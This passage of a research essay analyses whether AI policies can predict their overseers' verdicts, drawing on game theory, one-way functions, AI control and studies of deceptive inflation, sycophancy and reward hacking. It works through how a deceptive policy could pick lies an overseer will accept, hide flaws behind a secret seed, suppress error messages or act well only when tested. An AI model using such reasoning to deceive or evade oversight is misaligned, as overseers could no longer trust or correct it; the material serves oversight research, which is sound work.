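So log m has to be about k times the smaller of the two logarithms. In matching pennies both players have two moves, so the threshold is about 2ᵏ states, which is roughly a million for k = 20 and a trillion for k = 40. In rock-paper-scissors it is 3ᵏ, or about 3.5 billion for k = 20. The theorem describes the limit as k grows, so these figures only indicate the scale. The machine Neyman and Spencer construct can have up to 3k² times as many states, or 1,200 times as many for k = 20.

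Their machine is surprisingly crude:

1. It contains a very long list of random guesses at the hider's moves, each covering slightly more than k rounds.
2. It plays through one guess. In more than k rounds, a hider with k states has to return to a state it has already been in.
3. Each guess has two randomly marked points. If the guess was right in nearly every round between them, the machine repeats that stretch for as long as it keeps winning.
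4. Otherwise it moves on to the next guess.

Around 2ᵏ guesses will almost certainly include one that works. But a million guesses of 20 rounds each take 20 million rounds, and Neyman and Spencer do not establish how quickly a smarter player could succeed by other means.

A policy that wants to mislead its overseer doesn't need to predict every verdict, so it matters what a guesser below the threshold can do. There is no sudden jump at 2ᵏ, since a machine with 1.999ᵏ states already wins almost every round. Neyman and Spencer leave the exact level of prediction for smaller machines as an open problem, but a bound that they use in their proof limits it. Suppose the guesser has 2 to the power θk states, with θ between 0 and 1. For large k, it must be wrong in at least a share e of the rounds, where e is the solution below one half of

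−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) = 1 − θ.

For θ = ½ this gives 11%, and for θ = 0.1 it gives 32%. A machine whose size is the square root of the full threshold might therefore still win up to 89% of rounds. For k = 20, it would have about a thousand states instead of a million. Most of the exponential increase in size may be needed only for the last few percent of accuracy.

### How many coin tosses a player needs

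A hider who repeats the same k tosses is safe only from a guesser with too little memory to record them. A guesser with unlimited memory wins every round from the second repetition onwards, so the hider must keep making new tosses against such a guesser.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that if a hider has only (1 − ε)T random bits, or coin tosses, for T rounds, the best reply wins at least ε per round on average. With 900 tosses for 1,000 rounds, the hider loses at least 0.1 per round, or 100 in total. With only 20 tosses, the loss is at least 0.98 per round. The guesser works out which move is more likely, given the play so far, and plays that. For 20 tosses, the guesser must track about a million possible sequences. For 200 tosses, there are more sequences than anyone could list, so a real guesser could not use this method directly.

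*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extended the result to all two-player zero-sum games. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If a player needs at least β random bits for such an equilibrium in one round, that player needs at least βT for an equilibrium of T rounds.

In games that aren't zero-sum, players can sometimes manage with far less randomness. One example in the paper is a version of matching pennies with two extra moves, "cooperate" and "punish". Two players who cooperate get 3 each per round. A player who stops cooperating gains an extra 3 once, but the other player then punishes them in every remaining round. This threat keeps both players cooperating until the last round, when each tosses a coin, so each needs only one random bit however long the game is.

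All of this assumes players with unlimited computing power. Against an opponent with realistic limits, a hider can use a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random *seed* into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can tell from real coin tosses. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If they exist, a hider with a short secret seed can play matching pennies for a very long time without giving an efficient guesser more than a negligible advantage.

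Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient player in a zero-sum game can gain something against any opponent with too few random bits for the length of the game. The player makes safe, random moves while a learning algorithm works out the opponent's random bits from the moves so far. The player then uses the result to win an expected amount c in one round. The proof guarantees only one such win, so the average gain over T rounds is c/T per round, which shrinks as the game gets longer. Whether an efficient player could keep winning a constant amount per round is an open question.

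If one-way functions exist, a small machine with a secret seed can keep a far larger one from guessing its choices. An overseer can use a seed to hide which pages of a report it will check, and a policy can use one to hide where it has put a flaw, as it could hide the string x in the hash example. The policy can't hide the flaw this way if the overseer sees the seed in the policy's working.

### One-way functions at the end of 2026

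Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle *P versus NP*, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, because one-way functions can't exist if the answer is yes.

In October 2026 a related assumption turned out to be false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for N variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cN steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI released a proof that this is wrong, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch, describes OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from smaller factors, its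 running time is 2 to the power of a constant times

N × log log N / √(log N).

Simpler proofs soon followed, including one that Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month later.

The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions. These require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert them, and the new running time is still far above polynomial. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent is exactly N for a problem with 65,536 variables and falls to half of N only when the number of variables reaches 2²⁵⁶.

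Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that none of them brought P versus NP, which is still open, closer to a solution. Even a proof that P and NP differ might not show that one-way functions exist, because these must be hard to invert on typical inputs, and a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs. So a short seed is known to protect an overseer's choice of checks only if one-way functions exist, which is unproved, though private-key encryption relies on the same assumption.

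### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

Even unlimited computation does not guarantee that two players will learn to predict each other. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a version of matching pennies that players A and B play once a day for prizes instead of money. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

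A strictly rational player randomises only when both moves look exactly equally good. Suppose B expects, from the play so far, that A will show heads with probability 0.127. Heads and tails are then equally good for B only if B's tastes satisfy one exact equation. Because tastes can take any value within a range, the chance of this is zero, so B will choose one side for certain. The same is true of A. If both predicted well, each would foresee the other's choice, but no pair of definite choices would suit both, as with Wolpert's two computers. At least one of them must therefore be predicting badly.

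That argument covers players who care only about today's prize. Foster and Young prove that the result also holds for players who plan ahead, regardless of their initial beliefs and how they learn from past moves. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that their average squared error does not go to zero. Foster and Young write in the published abstract that some prediction is substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

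The theorem requires several conditions, few of which hold in oversight. The players must be uncertain about each other's payoffs. They must be perfectly rational, so that any difference in payoff, however small, decides their move, whereas a language model usually samples its outputs and may respond only slightly to a small advantage. They must learn only from observed actions, whereas an overseer can run copies of the policy or read its reasoning. The underlying game must also be one in which both players randomise in every equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

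### Random verdicts and random checks

Oversight isn't a zero-sum game, because the interests of the policy and the overseer conflict only over outputs that the overseer would reject if it knew more. When the policy submits a sound design for a cooling system, both benefit if the overseer accepts it, and nobody is worse off if the policy predicted that it would.

A hider in matching pennies loses nothing by tossing a coin, because neither side is the right answer, but an overseer's verdict can be wrong. If an overseer reverses one verdict in ten at random, no policy can predict more than 90% of its verdicts, but the overseer also becomes worse at its job. It rejects a tenth of the sound reports it would have accepted, and a lie it would always have caught now gets through 10% of the time. A lie that would always have fooled it still succeeds 90% of the time.

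Random page checks don't have this drawback. They are the part of oversight that resembles matching pennies, because the policy does better when its flaw is on a page the overseer skips, and the overseer does better when it checks that page. A secret seed works here against a policy of any realistic size. Fresh coin tosses also work if the overseer chooses the pages after receiving the report, and they don't require assuming that one-way functions exist. But neither method makes it harder to predict whether the overseer will recognise a flaw on a page it checks.

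### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI system manage it. If the company instructs the system to cooperate, Alice and the company make $25,000 each. If the company instructs it to defect, the company takes all $150,000, which is her savings plus the profit. Without simulation, Alice expects the company to take her money, so she declines.

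Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox, and the system can't tell or can't react when she does. In the best equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the rest of the time, while the company defects 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then earns Alice, in thousands of dollars,

0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25,

and simulating earns her 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25. The company makes $25,000 either way, because a defection succeeds only one time in six and 150/6 = 25. So both sides gain from Alice's ability to simulate, though some defection remains. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would not use it more often. The company would instead defect only 1% of the time.

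Kovařík and colleagues prove that both players can gain in this way whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulation is cheap enough. In other games the results vary:

- In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain.
- In their "commitment game", only the simulated player gains. That player can settle on an action that would normally be unattractive, and the simulator, having seen it, has to adapt.
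- In a third game, both lose. Two partners could earn 100 each from a business, but one of them has to protect their share with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, the owner expects to be robbed and refuses to start the business.

An overseer that runs copies of a policy is in Alice's position. The policy may also benefit from being checkable in this way, because the overseer can then accept more of its work. A policy that could simulate its overseer's choice of checks would be more like the partner who can guess the password. An overseer that expected this might refuse to rely on the policy at all, which would be bad for both.

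The results change if the simulated player can use random numbers that the simulator can't reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the simulator learns only the probability of each action. In the paper's version of the trust game, cooperation pays each side $20,000, a defection costs Alice $100,000, and simulation costs her $2,000. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust Bob's robot if it cooperates more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83%. Bob therefore has no reason to build one that cooperates much more often. But at 83% Alice roughly breaks even on trusting the robot and can't recover the $2,000. She stops simulating and no longer trusts the robot, so neither side gains.

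Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, with less to win and less to lose. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she will choose partial trust, which earns Bob less. This gives Bob a reason to keep the rate at 88%, where full trust leaves Alice about $6,000 ahead before the cost of simulating, so both can gain. Learning only probabilities also helps protect privacy, because simulating someone who picks a password at random shows only that the password is random.

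It therefore matters to an overseer whether the copies it runs use the same random numbers as the original. If they do, the overseer learns what the policy did. If not, it learns how often the policy misbehaves, and a policy that misbehaves just rarely enough could still be worth using. In that case, the overseer would benefit from an option between accepting and rejecting a design, such as using it only in a pilot plant.

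### An agent that cannot tell tests from real use

In the trust game, simulation works only if the AI system can't tell that Alice is simulating it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study this condition in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. In their model, a developer has an AI agent that may be misaligned, and tests it before deciding whether to deploy it. Each test looks exactly like the real task, and the developer resets the agent's memory each time. The agent knows this setup, but not whether the current task is real or how many tasks it has already done. Economists call this *imperfect recall*.

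Deploying an agent that takes the good action is worth G to the developer, and deploying one that takes the bad action is worth −1. A misaligned agent gets R from taking the bad action in deployment and −1 from taking the good one. If the developer doesn't deploy the agent, both get zero. If a misaligned agent could recognise the tests, it would take the good action in all of them and the bad action in deployment, so the tests would be worthless.

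Since it can't recognise them, it has to behave in the same way throughout. Let γ be the probability that it takes the good action each time, and suppose that the developer deploys only agents that pass all N tests. A misaligned agent's expected payoff is

γᴺ × [R(1 − γ) − γ],

and the best it can do is to set

γ = R/(R + 1) × N/(N + 1).

If R = 3, a misaligned agent facing a single test takes the good action 37.5% of the time, which is also its chance of deployment. With nine tests it takes the good action 67.5% of the time, but it has to do so nine times in a row to be deployed, so its chance of deployment is about 3%. An aligned agent always passes. The tests therefore *screen* out most misaligned agents and *discipline* the few that get through, which behave well about two-thirds of the time.

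The developer gains most. Suppose G = 1 and one agent in five is misaligned. If misaligned agents can recognise the tests and the developer deploys every agent, its average payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Perfect screening raises this to 0.8. A more lenient rule does better still, because misaligned agents behave well up to 75% of the time in exchange for a good chance of deployment. Each of them is then worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to the developer, and the average approaches 0.9. A misaligned agent's own expected payoff under this rule is close to zero. If R or G is small enough that R ≤ 1/G, the developer cannot profit from deploying misaligned agents, and screening is the best it can do.

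The developer has to commit to a deployment rule in advance to get the most out of disciplining, but screening works even without a commitment. With one, screening still works if the agent gets some unreliable clues about whether a task is real, although it may take many more tests. This approach doesn't require the developer to have more computing power than the agent or to predict what it will do, but the tests must be realistic enough, which gets harder as agents get better at noticing small differences between tests and real tasks.

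Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers every test but doesn't know how many there will be. If the developer can firmly commit to a plan in advance, using a random number of tests works nearly as well as erasing the agent's memory. Without that commitment, randomizing the number is useless, because the developer won't follow through on the deployments it requires. To keep the agent unsure whether it is still being tested, the developer must sometimes deploy it at a point where a misaligned agent is certain to take the bad action, and a developer who is free to reconsider at that point would not deploy it.

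## How accurate a prediction deception and flattery require

A policy that has worked out the truth can predict an overseer who is always right. Being able to predict this overseer does no harm, because the overseer accepts only correct reports.

A deceptive policy has to predict the overseer's errors, in particular which false answers the overseer will accept. Suppose the policy could give 1,000 different false answers, and the overseer would wrongly accept 50 of them. A predictor that always predicts rejection is correct on 95% of these answers, but it never finds a lie that would work. A second predictor picks out 20 answers as ones the overseer will accept, and is correct on 19 of them. On the other 980, it does no better than a coin toss. A deceptive policy could use this second predictor, even though it is correct on only about 51% of the answers overall.

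The danger of a rule that predicts the overseer's verdict with little compute depends on how accurate the policy's predictions are on the few false answers it would actually give. The fraction ε of outputs on which the rule gets the verdict wrong is therefore a poor guide to that danger.

### When a lie pays

Suppose an accepted falsehood gains the policy G, a rejected one costs it L, and an honest answer earns zero. If the overseer accepts the falsehood with probability p, lying pays on average when

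pG − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(G + L).

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) contains the same threshold, with an adjustment for any difference in what honest and misleading reports cost to prepare.

With G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 90%. The second predictor is right about 19 of its 20 chosen answers, or 95%, so a policy that used it would gain 19 and lose 9, for an average gain of 0.5 per lie. But the policy needs to estimate its own accuracy correctly. If the overseer accepted only 80% of the chosen answers, each lie would lose 1 on average.

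Developers can remove the gain by raising the penalty. With L = 99, the threshold is 0.99, and the same 20 lies lose an average of 4 each. Developers can instead keep the original penalty and check a random 10% of items against the truth, whatever the overseer's verdict. The chance that a chosen lie survives then falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, below the original threshold of 0.9, and each lie loses 0.45 on average.

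Random checks work even against a policy that predicts the overseer perfectly. Suppose the policy is certain that the overseer will accept a lie, and it gains 1 if the lie goes uncaught and loses 9 if a check catches it. Checking 10% of items at random brings the expected gain from lying to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. In general, for a gain G and a loss L, checking more than G/(G + L) of the items makes the expected gain negative. But the check has to establish the truth, for example by building a small version of the cooling system and running it. If a flaw is too hard to find, the check is only another verdict, which the policy may be able to predict.

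### Penalties in training

None of this requires the model to consciously weigh gains and losses. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. In this sense G and L are differences in reward, and L can easily be close to zero.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an agent facing a task it cannot solve honestly. Giving up takes no effort and earns no reward. Cheating earns a reward of 1 unless a monitor detects it, in which case the developer withholds the reward. An agent caught cheating therefore loses only the effort it put into cheating and hiding it. If that effort is equivalent to a reward of 0.04, the agent gains on average by cheating unless the monitor detects more than 96% of cheating.

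The developer can add a fine, but in one of Hochberg's examples it has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. If the monitor flags honest work as often as it flags hidden cheating, no fine is large enough to deter the cheating.

An alternative is to reward the agent for reporting that it can't solve the task. If an honest answer earns H instead of zero, the threshold for lying rises to (L + H)/(G + L). With G = 1, L = 9 and H = 0.5, the threshold is 0.95, so the 20 lies earn no more than honest answers would. The agent might then claim that it can't do tasks it can do, so Hochberg's developer checks a share of these reports and gives no reward for the false ones.

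Raising L has a side effect if the overseer responds to incentives too, as copies trained to do the checking would. Agarwal and colleagues model a *solver*, which may give a persuasive wrong answer, and an *auditor*, which pays a cost for each check. At the equilibrium of their basic game, the auditor checks with probability

(solver's gain from misbehaving) / (reward for behaving well − reward when caught).

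With a gain of 1 and a difference in rewards of 10, the auditor checks 10% of the time. If the developer raises the difference to 100, the auditor checks 1% of the time, and the solver misbehaves as often as before. How often the solver behaves well at this equilibrium depends only on the auditor's rewards. For example, if the auditor earns 10 for catching a wrong answer, loses 1 for each check and loses 2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well (10 − 1)/(10 + 2) = 75% of the time.

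This equilibrium is generally not stable, and Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as training proceeds. When they tried this in a single training run on programming problems, the solver's rate of submitting wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed at about 60%. On a separate benchmark the solver again submitted fewer wrong programs, but it also declined to answer much more often. A developer who sets the checking rate by a fixed rule, as with the random 10% check, doesn't have to worry about the auditor's incentives.

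### Flattery needs only a slight edge

A sycophantic policy needs much less accurate predictions than a deceptive one, because there is often no separate penalty for flattery. Suppose a rater compares two answers, and training gives 1 to the preferred answer and 0 to the other. A policy that picks at random earns 0.5 on average. If it can predict which answer the rater will prefer 55% of the time, it earns 0.55. Over 100,000 comparisons, it gains 5,000 points over random choice, although it is never close to certain about any one of them. A policy that can identify the true answer gains by giving the false one whenever the rater is more likely than not to prefer it, so the threshold is 0.5 instead of the 0.9 for deception.

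*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with how developers test models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". L is then zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A model can learn to guess like this without predicting anything about its grader.

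Training can also increase sycophancy in a model that makes no predictions about its raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. Suppose that a share a of a model's responses agree with a user's false belief before this training. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the frequency of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1. If the average factor is m₁ for responses that agree and m₀ for responses that correct the user, the new share that agree is

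a m₁ / (a m₁ + (1 − a) m₀).

If 20% of responses agreed at first and m₁ is twice m₀, the share rises to 33%. If only 0.1% agreed at first, it rises to 0.2%, so agreement increases little when the model already assigned high probability to the facts.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user pushes for a wrong answer, and for each they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest.

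Copies assisting the overseer could help by convincing raters that a correction is right, which would move more prompts into the group where training reduces sycophancy. But copies of a sycophantic policy may themselves agree with the rater's false belief. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

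### What a policy can learn from its own judgment

Suppose an overseer consults five copies about a false answer, each copy has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, and the overseer accepts if at least three miss it. If the copies err independently, the chance of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If they always err together, it is 20%, and the overseer might as well consult one copy. Real judges' errors are partly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten language-model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

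Correlated errors are also easier to predict. Before submitting a false answer, a policy can judge the answer afresh, as a copy would, and see whether it notices the flaw. One such trial is enough to predict the other copies' judgments if the copies always err together, but it gives no information about them if the copies err independently.

For cases in between, suppose the copies all reach the same judgment on some share of items and judge independently on the rest. The policy can't distinguish between the two kinds of item.

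| Share of items judged alike | Chance that the overseer accepts a false answer | The same chance after one trial judgment misses the flaw | After three trial judgments all miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15% | 75% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 53% | 96% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.9 and half the items judged alike, three trial judgments are enough to make lying worthwhile, but one is not. About one false answer in ten would pass all three. Three full judgments take 3C of compute, which is more than the policy has available but less than it would need to simulate five copies and a human. Shorter judgments might work nearly as well, and the policy may already have learned in training which flaws the copies tend to miss.

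However, if copies of a policy keep missing a flaw when they judge its answer afresh, the policy may never have noticed the flaw either. If so, the answer is a mistake and not a deception, however reliably the copies accept it. To deceive, the policy must know something when it writes the answer that a copy doesn't know when reading it.

Suppose the model ran ten simulations of the cooling system, the system overheated in one of them, and the model left that one out of the report. All five copies miss the problem because the report doesn't contain the evidence. The policy can predict this without any trial judgments.

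### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF produces when the human sees only part of what the policy did. As before, U is the real value and B is the overseer's score, which here depends only on what the human saw. The human's overestimate is B − U and the underestimate is U − B, each set to zero when negative. RLHF favours policies with a high average B.

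Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to a policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy increases the human's average overestimate and also gets a higher average B.
- *Overjustification*: the policy reduces the human's average underestimate, but at the cost of a lower average U.

The paper's main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the human sees. Under that assumption, a policy that maximises B but not U must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to a policy that maximises U but not B.

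In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant tries to install a piece of software and can run the command in a way that hides any error message. If the log contains nothing about the software, the human doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the human scores a skipped installation at 0 and a visible failure at −1, and would score a hidden failure at −4 if they knew about it. If the human sees nothing in the log and thinks the probability of a hidden failure is s, they give a score of −4s. A hidden failure therefore scores higher than a visible one if s is less than 25%. In a simulation, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the level of suspicion that their theory predicted.

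An overseer can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on a long, detailed log, which the human would prefer not to read. If the human doubts that the absence of a message means success, the assistant does better to turn on the detailed log. This is overjustification, and it may be common when an overseer distrusts everything.

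Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definitions deliberately leave out what goes on inside the policy. He gave the example of a child who sweeps dirt under the couch instead of cleaning the house. A policy that learned to do the same by trial and error would count as deceptive even if it had no model of its overseer's beliefs.

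This notion is broader than that of a deceptive policy that represents its answers as false, and it weakens premise 3, that a policy must compute the verdict to mislead the overseer reliably. Training can find the overseer's errors instead, and the computation training uses doesn't count towards C. But it can find only errors that come up often enough. If the overseer accepts one lie in ten, with G = 1 and L = 9, a policy that lies indiscriminately loses an average of 8 per lie. Training will discourage lying in general unless the policy can tell which lies the overseer will accept.

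The gap between B and U disappears on average if the human knows exactly what the policy does in every situation and reasons perfectly. Such a human could score the policy correctly without watching it, by working out its average result. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but copies could bring an overseer closer to it. The overseer could run the policy many times in a test environment where everything is visible, measure how often the policy hides errors, and adjust how suspicious to be accordingly. This works only if the policy can't tell the test from the real task.

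*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about an assistant that shares the human's goals. A human who knows the assistant's policy can have *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time, even if the assistant withholds information. Withholding information makes the human less certain but not systematically wrong. If the policy changes between rounds, the human only needs to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes.

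Emmons and colleagues also show that an assistant with entirely good aims should sometimes withhold information, for example when a person would make more mistakes with all the details than with a simpler picture. An overseer therefore can't treat every omission as evidence of deception.

Developers could also correct for the human's errors afterwards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the approval as a reward for grasping the ball, not for hovering in front of it.

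Lang and colleagues tried a correction of this kind in four small simulations. It led to the best policy in three, once partly by luck. The correction can fail even with a perfect model of the human's beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the feedback can't show how much the human minds errors being hidden.

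Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to build the belief models. Such a model would also predict the overseer's errors, which a deceptive policy needs to do. Predictable errors are therefore most dangerous when the policy can predict them but the developers can't.

### How much two parties must say to agree

An overseer that shared all of the policy's relevant knowledge would leave it no errors to exploit, but passing on everything a large model knows is hopeless. A result in the theory of communication suggests that it may not be necessary. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two honest, perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly continue to disagree, even if they have since learned different things. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long they would have to talk. To agree within ε on a number between 0 and 1, with probability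 at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange only about

1/(δε²)

messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, this is on the order of 1,000 messages, and two bits per message are enough. The number doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

The parties can take turns announcing their current estimates without explaining their evidence, and each learns something from the other's announcement. Aaronson also uses Robin Hanson's result that once Alice has announced her estimate, she should expect Bob's next estimate to equal it on average. If Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Bob says 5%, she should expect her reply to move him to about 90%, not to a compromise. The third position's claim that a policy's best guess at a better-informed overseer's estimate is the policy's own estimate relies on the same rule.

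Little of this carries over directly to a human and a language model, because they don't start from the same probabilities. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of shared starting probabilities and finds that the number of messages can grow in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states. The bounds become exponentially worse when the parties have limited computing power and their messages are noisy.

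Computation is a problem even with shared starting probabilities. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε = 0.1. He says the procedure isn't practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect reasoning and shared starting probabilities with calibration conditions that real algorithms can meet. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to protocols that also combine what the parties know, although the parties exchange only predictions.

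Both parties must also report their estimates honestly. A policy that estimates a 5% chance that the system is safe can report 90%, and an overseer that trusts the report will move its own estimate towards 90%. In that case, the number of messages needed for agreement doesn't matter. The overseer could compare this report with the copies' reports, but if training has taught the policy to misreport, the copies may misreport too.

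Agreement also does not make an estimate correct, and Aaronson measures only whether the parties agree. Five copies with the same blind spot can agree from the start that an unsafe cooling system is safe, and a human who trusts them will probably agree too.

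## What experiments show about models predicting other models and themselves

No study so far seems to have asked a model to predict the verdict of a human who is working with copies of it. Most experiments on easier versions of the task test how well a single model can be predicted, and a few measure how often several AI judges make mistakes on the same items. The results give rough estimates for some of the quantities assumed in the worked examples so far.

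### Reproducing an older model's mistakes

Developers often use an older, more trusted model to check a newer one. If the newer model can predict how the older one would answer a question, it may also be able to predict which flaws the older one would miss. In 2026 an independent researcher spent a day testing whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could predict older models' answers.

Most of the tests used multiple-choice mathematics questions with four options. The researcher counted only questions that the older model got wrong, because on the others a newer model could match it just by choosing the correct answer. The newer model answered each question twice, once normally and once in imitation of the older model. It had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

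GPT-4o answered 105 questions wrong. GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer on 24 of them when answering normally, and on 52 when asked to imitate GPT-4o by considering what mistakes it would probably make. Picking at random from the three wrong options on each question would match about 35. So GPT-5.4 had some ability to predict which wrong answers were likely.

GPT-5.4 was much less able to predict which wrong answers GPT-4o in particular would give. The researcher changed only the name of the model to be imitated, then examined the questions on which the two named models had given different answers. A perfect imitator would change its answer every time. GPT-5.4 kept the same answer on 93.4% of these questions, and Opus on 96.6%. GPT-5.4 was apparently imitating a weaker model in general, not the specific model named.

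Asking other models to imitate the older model worked less well. Opus tended to predict that the older model would solve the problem and then gave the correct answer, so the request made its imitation worse. Qwen 3.5 27B became less confident in its answers but hardly changed them. Its preferred answer matched the older model's 56.0% of the time before the request and 56.2% after.

Matching 52 answers out of 105 would not be enough for a deceptive policy that needs to be 90% sure of each lie. The count also leaves out the questions that the older model got right. A request that leads GPT-5.4 to predict mistakes everywhere would produce more matches on these 105 questions and fewer on the rest, but a policy choosing a lie has to tell the two kinds of question apart. In one respect, though, the test was harder than predicting an overseer's verdict. A verdict has only two values, so a policy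 needs to predict only that a copy will miss a flaw, not which wrong answer it will give.

When the older models could reason step by step, they became much harder to match. Haiku 3's accuracy rose from 37.6% to 84.8%, and GPT-4o mini's from 42.4% to 93.6%. GPT-5.4 got 74.4% right without reasoning, so its normal answers must have differed from Haiku 3's on at least a tenth of the questions. This is some reason for an overseer to have its assistants reason at length. But only the older models could reason in this comparison, whereas a policy usually gets as much computation as each copy that checks it. If the policy can also solve the problem, it will match the copy wherever the copy is right.

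The study also used only prompting, so it provides little evidence about a policy that has seen thousands of the overseer's verdicts in training. It tested how well a model imitates answers to exam questions, not how well it predicts verdicts on its own work. The targets were single older models, which differ from the imitator more than a copy would.

### Whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself

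A policy might be better at predicting its copies than GPT-5.4 was at predicting GPT-4o. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. In each example, Llama had to predict a property of the answer it would give to a question, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples about Llama. Neither model could reason in writing before predicting.

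On kinds of question that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Even when given more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted it less accurately than Llama did. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have *privileged access* to facts about themselves, information that an outside observer cannot get from examples of their behaviour.

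They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If copies of a policy change during training, the policy's expectations about them may therefore partly adjust without new training in prediction.

However, the advantage disappeared on the tasks most like oversight. The trained models could not predict the length of their own responses, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive, any better than always guessing the most common result. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by quickly simulating the start of its answer. If so, this would not work for long answers, such as a copy's review of a forty-page safety report.

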